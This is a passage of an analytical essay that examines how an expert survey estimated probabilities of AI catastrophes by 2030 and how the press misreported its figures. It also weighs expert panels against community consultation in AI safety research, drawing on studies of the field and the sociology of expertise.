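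World output is more than $100 trillion a year, so on this reading a steady loss of less than 0.02 per cent of it would count as a catastrophe. Someone who reads the rubric that way could reasonably give a probability close to 100 per cent. The organisers can't tell from their data how many people read it that way.

The same ambiguity affects the claim that risks this large are "intolerable" under many risk-governance frameworks, which Saeri and colleagues support with two sets of American dam-safety guidelines. The comparison is fair if the panel meant a million deaths, even if it overestimated the probability tenfold, because nobody would accept a dam with a 1 per cent chance of killing a million people in five years. It is much weaker if the panel meant $100 billion in accumulated fraud, which societies already put up with.

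### Who is behind the averages

All 272 panellists answered only one question on seriousness, which asked for their top concerns, and their answers were scattered. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got 26.8 per cent, followed by power centralisation with 23.5 per cent. Competitive dynamics tied for first in severity but wasn't among the top five concerns. Unsafe overreliance on AI ranked eighth for concern and twentieth for severity. The probability of catastrophe for each risk comes from the 34 to 163 people who chose to rate it.

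The intervals in the table are easy to misread as the range of expert opinion, but they get narrower as the panel grows, even if the panellists disagree as much as ever. A rough calculation recovers the disagreement. For dangerous capabilities:

- The interval extends about 4.75 points either side of the mean, and dividing by 1.96 gives a standard error of about 2.4.
- Multiplying by the square root of 120 raters gives a standard deviation of about 26 points.

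Probabilities can't go below zero, so a mean of 21.5 with a standard deviation of 26 implies many low answers and a smaller number of very high ones. Suppose 90 of the 120 raters said 7 per cent and the other 30 said 65. The mean would be 21.5 and the interval about 17 to 26, almost the same as the published one, yet three-quarters of the panel would have answered below 10 per cent. The real answers are surely more varied, but the statement that "experts judged the risk to be above 10 per cent" may be wrong about most of the experts who rated it.

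Saeri and colleagues concede that a self-selected panel of specialists may be unusually worried, and they describe the figures as a summary of beliefs, not as calibrated frequencies. They defend the panel's estimates as broadly consistent with those on forecasting platforms, "within an order of magnitude". That is a loose standard, because a panel estimate of 20 per cent would meet it even if the platforms' estimate were 2 per cent.

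### Why the figures can't be added up

It's tempting to combine 18 risks of 10 per cent each into one figure for AI as a whole. Adding them gives 180 per cent, which can't be a probability. Treating them as independent gives the chance that at least one happens:

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85

That is 85 per cent, but the risks share causes. If companies race and regulators fail, for example, several of the risks probably rise together. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a "bad" world in which each risk has a 46 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, and an 80 per cent chance of a "good" world in which each has a 1 per cent chance. Each risk still has a 10 per cent chance overall (0.2 × 46 + 0.8 × 1), but the combined figure is much lower.

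| Relationship between the 18 risks | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Independent | 85% |
| Mostly driven by one shared cause | 33% |
| All happen together or not at all | 10% |

The categories also overlap. Saeri and colleagues give the example of an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon, which plausibly belongs under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". They say that they didn't assess the joint probability of the outcomes and that the outcomes are likely to be correlated.

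The organisers could have avoided the problem by also asking all 272 people, "What is the chance that AI causes at least one catastrophe of any kind by 2030?" Readers will want that number, and without it some will make one up.

### From the paper to the news

The study's own publicity dropped some caveats before any journalist was involved. The press release, GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), warns against combining the figures. But one of its headings places AI risks "far above standard tolerability thresholds", although the paper uses 10 per cent only as a reference level. Neil Thompson, who directs MIT FutureTech and co-wrote the study, calls the findings "a call to arms" in the release. MIT's website says the 18 risks "carry" at least a 10 per cent probability, which makes the experts' estimates sound like measurements.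 The headline of MIT Sloan's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* attributes the findings to the whole panel, though no more than 163 experts rated any one risk.

The website also says experts point to three implications, including enforceable rules and international coordination. Some panellists argued for regulation in their comments, but the organisers never asked the panel to choose between policies. Similarly, the paper's conclusion says the experts judged that "sensible regulations" could reduce the worst risks, but the scenario they rated mentions only pragmatic, cost-effective efforts.

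News reports introduced errors of their own. The headline of International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) claims that one in five scientists think AI could develop dangerous capabilities. But the panel's average probability was about 20 per cent, and if every panellist had given that figure, all of them would have thought a catastrophe possible. The article's summary then presents the 20 per cent as the chance that AI as a whole does something catastrophic, which the organisers did not ask the panel to estimate.

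NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* gives the five probabilities without intervals and doesn't mention that they assume no new safeguards. It also ranks the five risks by probability, with false information last at 12.8 per cent, but these are the risks with the highest mean severity. Some other risks had a higher chance of catastrophe than false information, including AI systems that pursue their own goals (about 17 per cent) and governance failure (about 14 per cent).

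IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, in the Australian trade press, opens with a "very real risk" of an international catastrophe within five years and treats the result as a finding of all 272 experts. It is more careful further down, where it reports that the panelists' top concerns varied widely and that two of the funder's staff took part. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk. Is governance keeping up?* credits the survey with putting "hard numbers" behind a warning, although the numbers are averages of personal estimates. It also quotes Andrew Gamino-Cheong, a co-founder of the company Trustible and a co-author of the study. A panel this large includes many of the people a reporter would call for an outside opinion.

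TechTarget also compares the study with US policy, citing an executive order on voluntary early government access to advanced AI models. It attributes the order to alarm about the ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview to find and exploit software flaws. Since the order was a reaction to a particular model, it isn't evidence that the survey influenced anyone, but it does affect how to read the figures. The panel finished in November 2025, and its business-as-usual estimates assume that nobody adds any measures before 2030. Governments have already begun to depart from that scenario, if only slightly, so those estimates would no longer be forecasts even if the panel were perfectly calibrated.

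### Questions to ask of any expert study

1. Who could have joined the panel, and who decided?
2. How many people did the organisers invite, how many answered, and did those who left differ from those who stayed?
3. How many panellists answered the particular question behind the headline?
4. What did the question tell them to assume, and could two careful people have read it differently?
5. What is the mildest outcome that would count as the event?
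6. Is the headline figure a mean or a median, and what did the middle half of the panel say?
7. Did the organisers fix their consensus criterion before they saw any answers?
8. How far did the answers move between rounds, and what reasons did people give for changing them?
9. Does the headline add up, rank or compare figures that the panel itself never put together?
10. Who paid, and would they or the panellists gain from an alarming answer or a reassuring one?

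## Whose expertise counts, and what that shows about the field

The GovAI, MIT, SaferAI and European studies all questioned experts. Critics see this as part of a pattern in which people who study AI risks mostly ask one another how large the risks are and what to do about them, and rarely ask the people who would suffer the harm. This pattern is harder to confirm than either side tends to suppose.

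### Does the field prefer experts?

Nobody seems to have counted how many AI governance studies use expert panels and how many use community consultation, so the claim that researchers prefer panels is an impression, although there is some relevant evidence.

The closest thing to a count is in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), which compares 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 AI safety papers, drawn partly from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. AI safety researchers mostly work on how capable systems might fail, escape control or help attackers, while AI ethics researchers mostly work on harms that existing systems already cause, such as biased decisions, and on who should answer for them. Only the ethics papers discussed participatory methods, in which people with a stake in a system help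 to shape or assess it, as a way of reducing harm. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe such methods as "almost entirely absent" from the safety papers.

This supports half of the complaint. Safety researchers seem to consult communities rarely, but that doesn't mean they often convene expert panels. Many safety papers report experiments on models and involve no consultation at all. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also sorted the papers by title and abstract, so they would have missed any consultation mentioned only in a methods section. They didn't separate out governance research, where a reader would most expect to find expert panels.

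Some projects have drawn on the public and others on experts. Anthropic trained a model on rules that members of the public had voted for. In 2023, OpenAI paid ten teams $100,000 each to try out democratic ways of setting rules for AI. The safety organisation FAR.AI published *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with people in the field about how a catastrophe might happen and which research would do most to prevent it. The interviewer asked them to reason for themselves and not defer to others.

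Work on AI ethics isn't uniformly participatory either. The 2023 study by Stahl and others, in which citizens' juries did badly, was a Delphi study of experts. *Regulating Reality* (2025), a study of how institutions govern AI-generated media, falls between expert and participatory research. Its material came from interviews with 13 people from the media, industry and civil society and with 10 policymakers. The interviewees had a stake in the subject but also dealt with it professionally.

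The most curious case is *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), in which Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues argue that AI research needs much more evidence from human participants. They based this argument on a survey of 93 researchers and interviews with 17 of them. Through their main recruitment channel, they invited only people with a qualification such as a published paper or a senior post. This was sensible, because they wanted to know what researchers think about research methods. A high share of expert panels would be a fault only if researchers were using them for questions that other people could answer better.

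A proper count would therefore have to record the questions as well as the methods. Two readers could take a random sample of governance papers from the past five years and note whom each study asked, and whether it asked for a forecast, a technical judgement or a value judgement. If most of the value judgements came from expert panels, the critics would have a strong case. Until somebody does this count, the evidence supports only the claim that participatory methods are much rarer in safety research than in ethics research.

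### Training and cost

One explanation for the rarity is that safety researchers have the wrong training. Bo and colleagues asked respondents to rate how much different factors had kept them from doing research with human participants, from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact). "Technical" researchers build, test or analyse models. "Sociotechnical" researchers come from fields such as psychology and social science, and "governance" covers policy, law and economics.

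| Barrier | Technical | Sociotechnical | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure how to carry out such studies | 1.9 | 0.87 | 1.9 |
| Prefer to use existing data | 1.7 | 0.71 | 1.8 |
| Lack of funding | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Lack of participants | 2 | 2 | 1.6 |

The groups differed significantly only on the top two rows. Governance researchers were as unsure of the methods as people who train models. This fits the idea that a background in economics or law leads people to see a probability as evidence and a transcript of a residents' meeting as anecdote. One technical student told the interviewers that qualitative evidence is perhaps easier to manipulate than numbers. A sociotechnical researcher complained that colleagues obsessed with scale don't see how much a careful interviewer can learn from ten people.

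Forecasting is one of four activities that hold the AI safety community together, according to *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024). The others are online forums and career advice, research papers, and prize competitions. The paper describes the community as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. Someone who joined the field through its forums and has read forecasts there for years will naturally think of a panel of forecasters when a question has no data. This is a plausible account of how the habit spreads, but a description of the community can't show that its members would have chosen other methods if they had entered the field differently.

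Money and time may explain as much as training does. Across all of Bo and colleagues' respondents, lack of time was the most serious barrier (2.6), followed by lack of funding (2.3). One interviewee said a computational paper costs less than $1,000. Another had planned a neuroscience study of people using AI that would have cost about $300,000, but dropped it after losing a grant. An expert survey such as GovAI's, which took some emails and a few minutes of each respondent's time, is near the cheap end of that range.

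The barriers that Bo and colleagues measured apply to all research with human participants, including expert surveys, so their figures can't show why a researcher would choose a panel over a citizens' assembly. The real reluctance may be greater, because volunteers for such a study probably like research with people more than the average safety researcher does.

### Harms without victims

Researchers can interview people a hiring algorithm has rejected, but much safety research concerns catastrophes that haven't happened, which have no victims to interview. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found attempts to imagine the world after the arrival of artificial general intelligence only in safety papers.

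Bo and colleagues tested whether the timing of a harm affects researchers' choice of method. Respondents read about four risks: programmers losing their skills, languages dying out, biased decisions in courts and hospitals, and human extinction. For each risk, they rated the usefulness of several methods, some involving people and some purely computational. Bo and colleagues then estimated how much more useful respondents found the methods involving people than the computational ones. The table applies these estimates to high-risk scenarios, in points on a five-point scale.

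| Respondents | Harm happening now | Future harm |
|---|---|---|
| Sociotechnical | 0.74 | 0.74 − 0.33 = 0.41 |
| Technical | 0.74 − 0.32 = 0.42 | 0.74 − 0.32 − 0.33 = 0.09 |

Technical researchers thinking about a future harm saw almost no advantage in studying people. The figure for governance researchers fell between those for technical and sociotechnical researchers, but it didn't differ significantly from the sociotechnical figure.

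The result fits the explanation, but the study used only one scenario of each type and gave each its own short list of methods, so the difference could come from the particular methods on offer. Although the study was designed to promote research with human participants, the extinction options that involved people relied on experts, through tests by expert red teamers and interviews with teams that had deployed powerful AI systems.

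The lack of victims is a better excuse for not consulting affected people on some risks than on others. Nobody has lived through a loss of control over AI, but nurses have worked through ransomware attacks on their hospitals, and pensioners have lost their savings to telephone fraud. Researchers who model what AI will add to these crimes could consult both groups. The choice of topic also limits the choice of methods. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that the field should count any work on preventing AI's harms as safety research, including work on bias, misinformation and privacy. The field has tended to treat these topics as marginal, though they have the most affected people to consult.

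### What governments ask for

Officials also want researchers' technical expertise. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that governments built the first of these institutes, which study and test advanced AI, around technical professionals. The American institute hired Paul Christiano and the British one hired Geoffrey Irving, both well-known researchers on making AI systems do what people intend. The paper links this focus on technical staff to the institutes' wish to attract talented people and to move quickly "with minimal political friction".

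The wish to avoid friction is probably the most telling part, because consultation tends to produce it. A minister who asks 40 residents whether they accept a risk may hear that they don't. But hiring engineers for a testing laboratory is weak evidence that officials want expert panels on everything. The EU's code of practice for AI companies lists community consultation next to expert panels, and its drafters consulted widely.

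### Small networks and shared funders

The remaining explanation is that researchers ask the people they know, and that they know one another because the same donors pay them. Ahmed and colleagues trace part of the community's growth to 2022, when the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency businessman Sam Bankman-Fried, gave grants to many of its organisations, projects and media outlets. The fund closed after his company went bankrupt later that year, but the community carried on. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a proposal for detecting loss of control over AI, warns that donors to AI safety are mostly in the United States, with fewer in Britain, and that they bring their own assumptions about AI risk. The warning is more credible because it comes from people who want such donors' money, but it isn't a measurement.

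Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then mapped which authors had written papers together. They report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field. The separate figures for safety and ethics are lower, at 73.5 and 68.2 per cent, probably because the overall figure treats authors with a mixed record differently. Of the 4,564 people with at least two papers, 51 per cent had used keywords from both fields.

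Roytburg and Miller also report that the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest routes between safety and ethics researchers. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random among the same authors, the figure was still 52.9 per cent, so most of the link's apparent fragility comes from the shape of the network, in which a few people have a great many co-authors. A better sign of separation is that 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5 per cent under random labels.

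Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at what the papers discuss instead of who wrote them, and found that 95.4 per cent didn't engage substantively with the other field. This is less striking than it sounds, because a paper about a bug in a robot's training has no reason to discuss unfair lending decisions. A language model scored the papers first, and the researchers' own scores initially agreed with it only moderately. Agreement rose after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their scores, so the final agreement isn't an independent check on the model's scoring.

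Together, these studies make it fairly certain that safety and ethics researchers form two loosely connected groups. None of them shows that this separation, or the shared funding, leads researchers to use expert panels. Testing this would require comparing the methods of projects with different funders, or following researchers who move from one group to the other.

### What people without credentials know

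The critique of expert panels draws on an older debate in the sociology of science about who counts as an expert. The best-known case in that debate is in Brian Wynne's *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992). After the 1986 Chernobyl accident, rain carried radioactive caesium onto the hills of Cumbria in north-west England, and the government restricted the sale of sheep. Scientists expected the contamination to fall within weeks. They based this on clay soils, which lock caesium away, but the hills have acid, peaty soils, so the grass kept absorbing it, and some restrictions lasted until 2012.

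The farmers had knowledge that the scientists needed. Researchers fenced sheep into small plots to test whether spreading a mineral on the ground would help. Farmers warned that sheep accustomed to open hillsides would lose condition in pens and spoil the results, and the researchers eventually abandoned the experiment. But the farmers' experience probably wouldn't have exposed the mistake about how soils hold caesium, which took measurements to discover.

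In *Impure Science* (1996), Steven Epstein describes how American AIDS activists learned the scientists' subject. Patients in drug trials were dying, so they shared pills and secretly took other medicines, which the rules forbade. Activists could tell researchers this, and could explain in the language of clinical trials why strict rules were producing bad data. Researchers changed some of the rules.

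In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), Harry Collins and Robert Evans tried to define the limits of such knowledge. They distinguish contributory expertise, which is enough to add to a field's work, from interactional expertise, which is enough to hold a competent conversation with those who do the work. The Cumbrian farmers had contributory expertise without any certificate, but most members of the public have neither kind in a given subject. Citizens may still have a right to a say in what a government does, but in this account that right is political and does not depend on expertise.

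An organiser can use the distinction to write entry criteria. Someone who appeals against automated benefit decisions for claimants knows how often the official reviewing a decision approves what the computer produced, so she has contributory expertise on whether human review works as a safeguard. She probably has none on the chance that a language model will help someone make a pathogen, and asking her to rate that risk would waste her time.

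### The case against expert authority

Critics hold that agreement among experts is evidence only if those experts could have disagreed. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues describe a close-knit community that relies heavily on trust and reputation, risks a monoculture of ideas and has great influence on policy for its size. Organisers who recruit a panel from such a community may end up reporting the community's starting assumptions as findings.

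A formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose every panellist's estimate contains some error, and the errors of any two panellists have a correlation of r. The average of n panellists is then only as precise as the average of this many independent ones:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With 272 panellists and a correlation of 0.1, the panel is equivalent to 272 ÷ 28.1, or just under 10, independent panellists. A panel of 1,000 would do hardly better, because this number cannot exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is 10 here. A modest shared bias can therefore cancel nearly all the benefit of a large panel, and no one could detect it from the answers alone.

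Nobody knows the real correlation for AI risk. In the 2022 persuasion tournament, the experts were far more worried about AI than the superforecasters and far more likely to have been to an effective altruism meet-up, but people may join that movement because they are worried. The median machine-learning researcher in the latest AI Impacts survey put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10 per cent, although the most worried may have been the likeliest to reply. The survey is still evidence that fear of an AI catastrophe extends well beyond the movement, but it doesn't show how much a shared outlook raises the estimates of panels that recruit from it.

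Critics also argue that the list of questions limits the results, because panellists can rate only the risks they are shown. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found several worries almost exclusively in the ethics papers, including software that manages workers and automated decisions that people cannot challenge. A panel whose organisers drew their list only from safety papers could not have rated these as serious. The rating scale can also leave out harms, and the MIT study's severity rubric had no column for harm to AI systems.

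This argument is correct, though limited, because it follows from how a questionnaire works. An old and inexpensive remedy is to start with an open round, as in Gordon and Helmer's 1964 study for RAND, where the panellists suggested the developments they later estimated dates for. Organisers could invite affected people to that round, even if only specialists estimate the probabilities afterwards.

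The strongest part of the critique is that entry criteria keep out people who know something the panel doesn't. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, written as governments were setting their research priorities, Lazar and Nelson (2023) argued that the prevailing technical agenda was inadequate and that only a "sociotechnical" approach could limit the dangers of advanced AI. Lazar's summary, in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, is that researchers should study the risks of an AI system as part of the larger social systems around it. Whether a faulty diagnostic tool injures patients, for instance, depends on how tired the doctors are, whether they dare to overrule it and who notices the mistakes. Ward staff are some of the best witnesses to all that, but few of them would meet the MIT study's entry criteria.

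Bo and colleagues describe a case in which evidence from users overturned technical researchers' assumptions. Researchers in explainable AI built tools that show why a model reached its answer, expecting this to help people make better use of the model. Experiments later showed that explanations can make people rely on the model too much and decide worse. This supports the claim that experts misjudge how people behave around AI. It gives less support to consultation, because the experimenters learned this by observing users. If they had asked, users might well have said that the explanations helped.

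The evidence shows that technical experts can be wrong about things other people are better placed to observe. In AI governance, however, no one has tested whether including affected people on a panel would have corrected a particular published estimate. To test this, organisers could, for example, ask two panels, one with hospital staff and one without, how often staff override a hospital's software, and check both estimates against the records.

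Even reformers sympathetic to community groups are unsure what role to offer them. A workshop report from Stanford Ethics in Society says community advocacy groups are notably missing from work on AI safety, but leaves open what they should do. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes that safety researchers publish their materials and open their claims to outside challenge. This would help rival scientists more than benefits claimants, who have no use for a dataset and had no say in what the researchers studied.

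### The case for expert authority

Defenders can point out that technical questions have better and worse answers, and that knowledge helps people find the better ones. The 2022 tournament confirms this, since its participants easily beat a sample of the educated public. But the most specialised person isn't always the best judge. In the laboratory trial with novices, the virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, because the question was really about what beginners could do.

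Governments also have to decide before the experts agree. A talk at the Australian National University, described on the page for RegNet's *AI governance and epistemic community theory*, discussed researchers who think that superintelligent AI could destroy or permanently disempower humanity. The speaker argued that expected-value considerations give decisive reason to assume that these researchers are broadly right, and that a refined theory of epistemic communities could help policymakers decide when to defer to them. The argument is attractive because ignoring a correct warning of such a disaster would do far more harm than heeding a mistaken one. However, the same reasoning would support deferring to any group that predicts a large enough disaster, so policymakers still need some independent sign that the group knows its subject. Ahmed and colleagues use the same concept to explain why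 outsiders should examine such a community's claims closely.

Some defenders think the critics are raising a separate problem. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* quotes Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, who called it absurd to treat the survival of civilisation and the diversity of AI-generated pictures as one problem. His objection makes sense for expert panels. Someone who knows a lot about biased images has no special knowledge of pathogens, and most members of a panel on "AI safety" in the widest sense would be guessing about one another's fields. But the critics can ask for separate panels, with a benefits adviser on one about benefits software and a hospital technician on one about ransomware.

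The best reply from defenders of expert panels is that consultation is at least as easy to steer. Whoever commissions it chooses the participants, the briefing material and the questions. In Anthropic's project with the public, the researchers wrote the first example statements, removed some of the participants' proposals and chose the scoring rule. They did this openly and for sensible reasons, but a less scrupulous company could use each of those steps to get the answer it wanted. An open consultation has a different weakness, because a trade association can ask all its members to reply, while most of the public will never hear of the consultation.

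Surveying the public is the cheapest form of consultation, but *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) warns against calling it participation. Surveys rarely follow people over time or let them discuss and settle conflicts. Opinion polls therefore share many of the faults that critics find in single-round expert surveys, and their respondents know less about the technology. Bo and colleagues worry about "human-washing", in which researchers add human participants to a badly designed study to make it look better founded. If a regulator or conference required consultation without specifying its form, many organisers would probably survey the public.

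This is a good argument against bad consultation, but it also applies to expert panels, which a company can fill with friendly academics just as easily. None of these studies compares how often each method gets captured, so it is still undecided whether consultation is more vulnerable.

Defenders also have evidence against the charge that expert panels care only about science-fiction disasters. The MIT panel put power centralisation near the top for both severity and concern, and it saw a serious chance of catastrophe from inequality and unemployment even after mitigations. The European panel's most common worry about the EU's approach was the concentration of power in American companies. This is clear evidence that such panels don't overlook these problems, at least when the organisers list them.

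The panels said less about who should deal with the problems. The experts Ojanen and colleagues questioned worried about a few companies holding too much power, yet ranked citizen participation last among their priorities, by a narrow margin.
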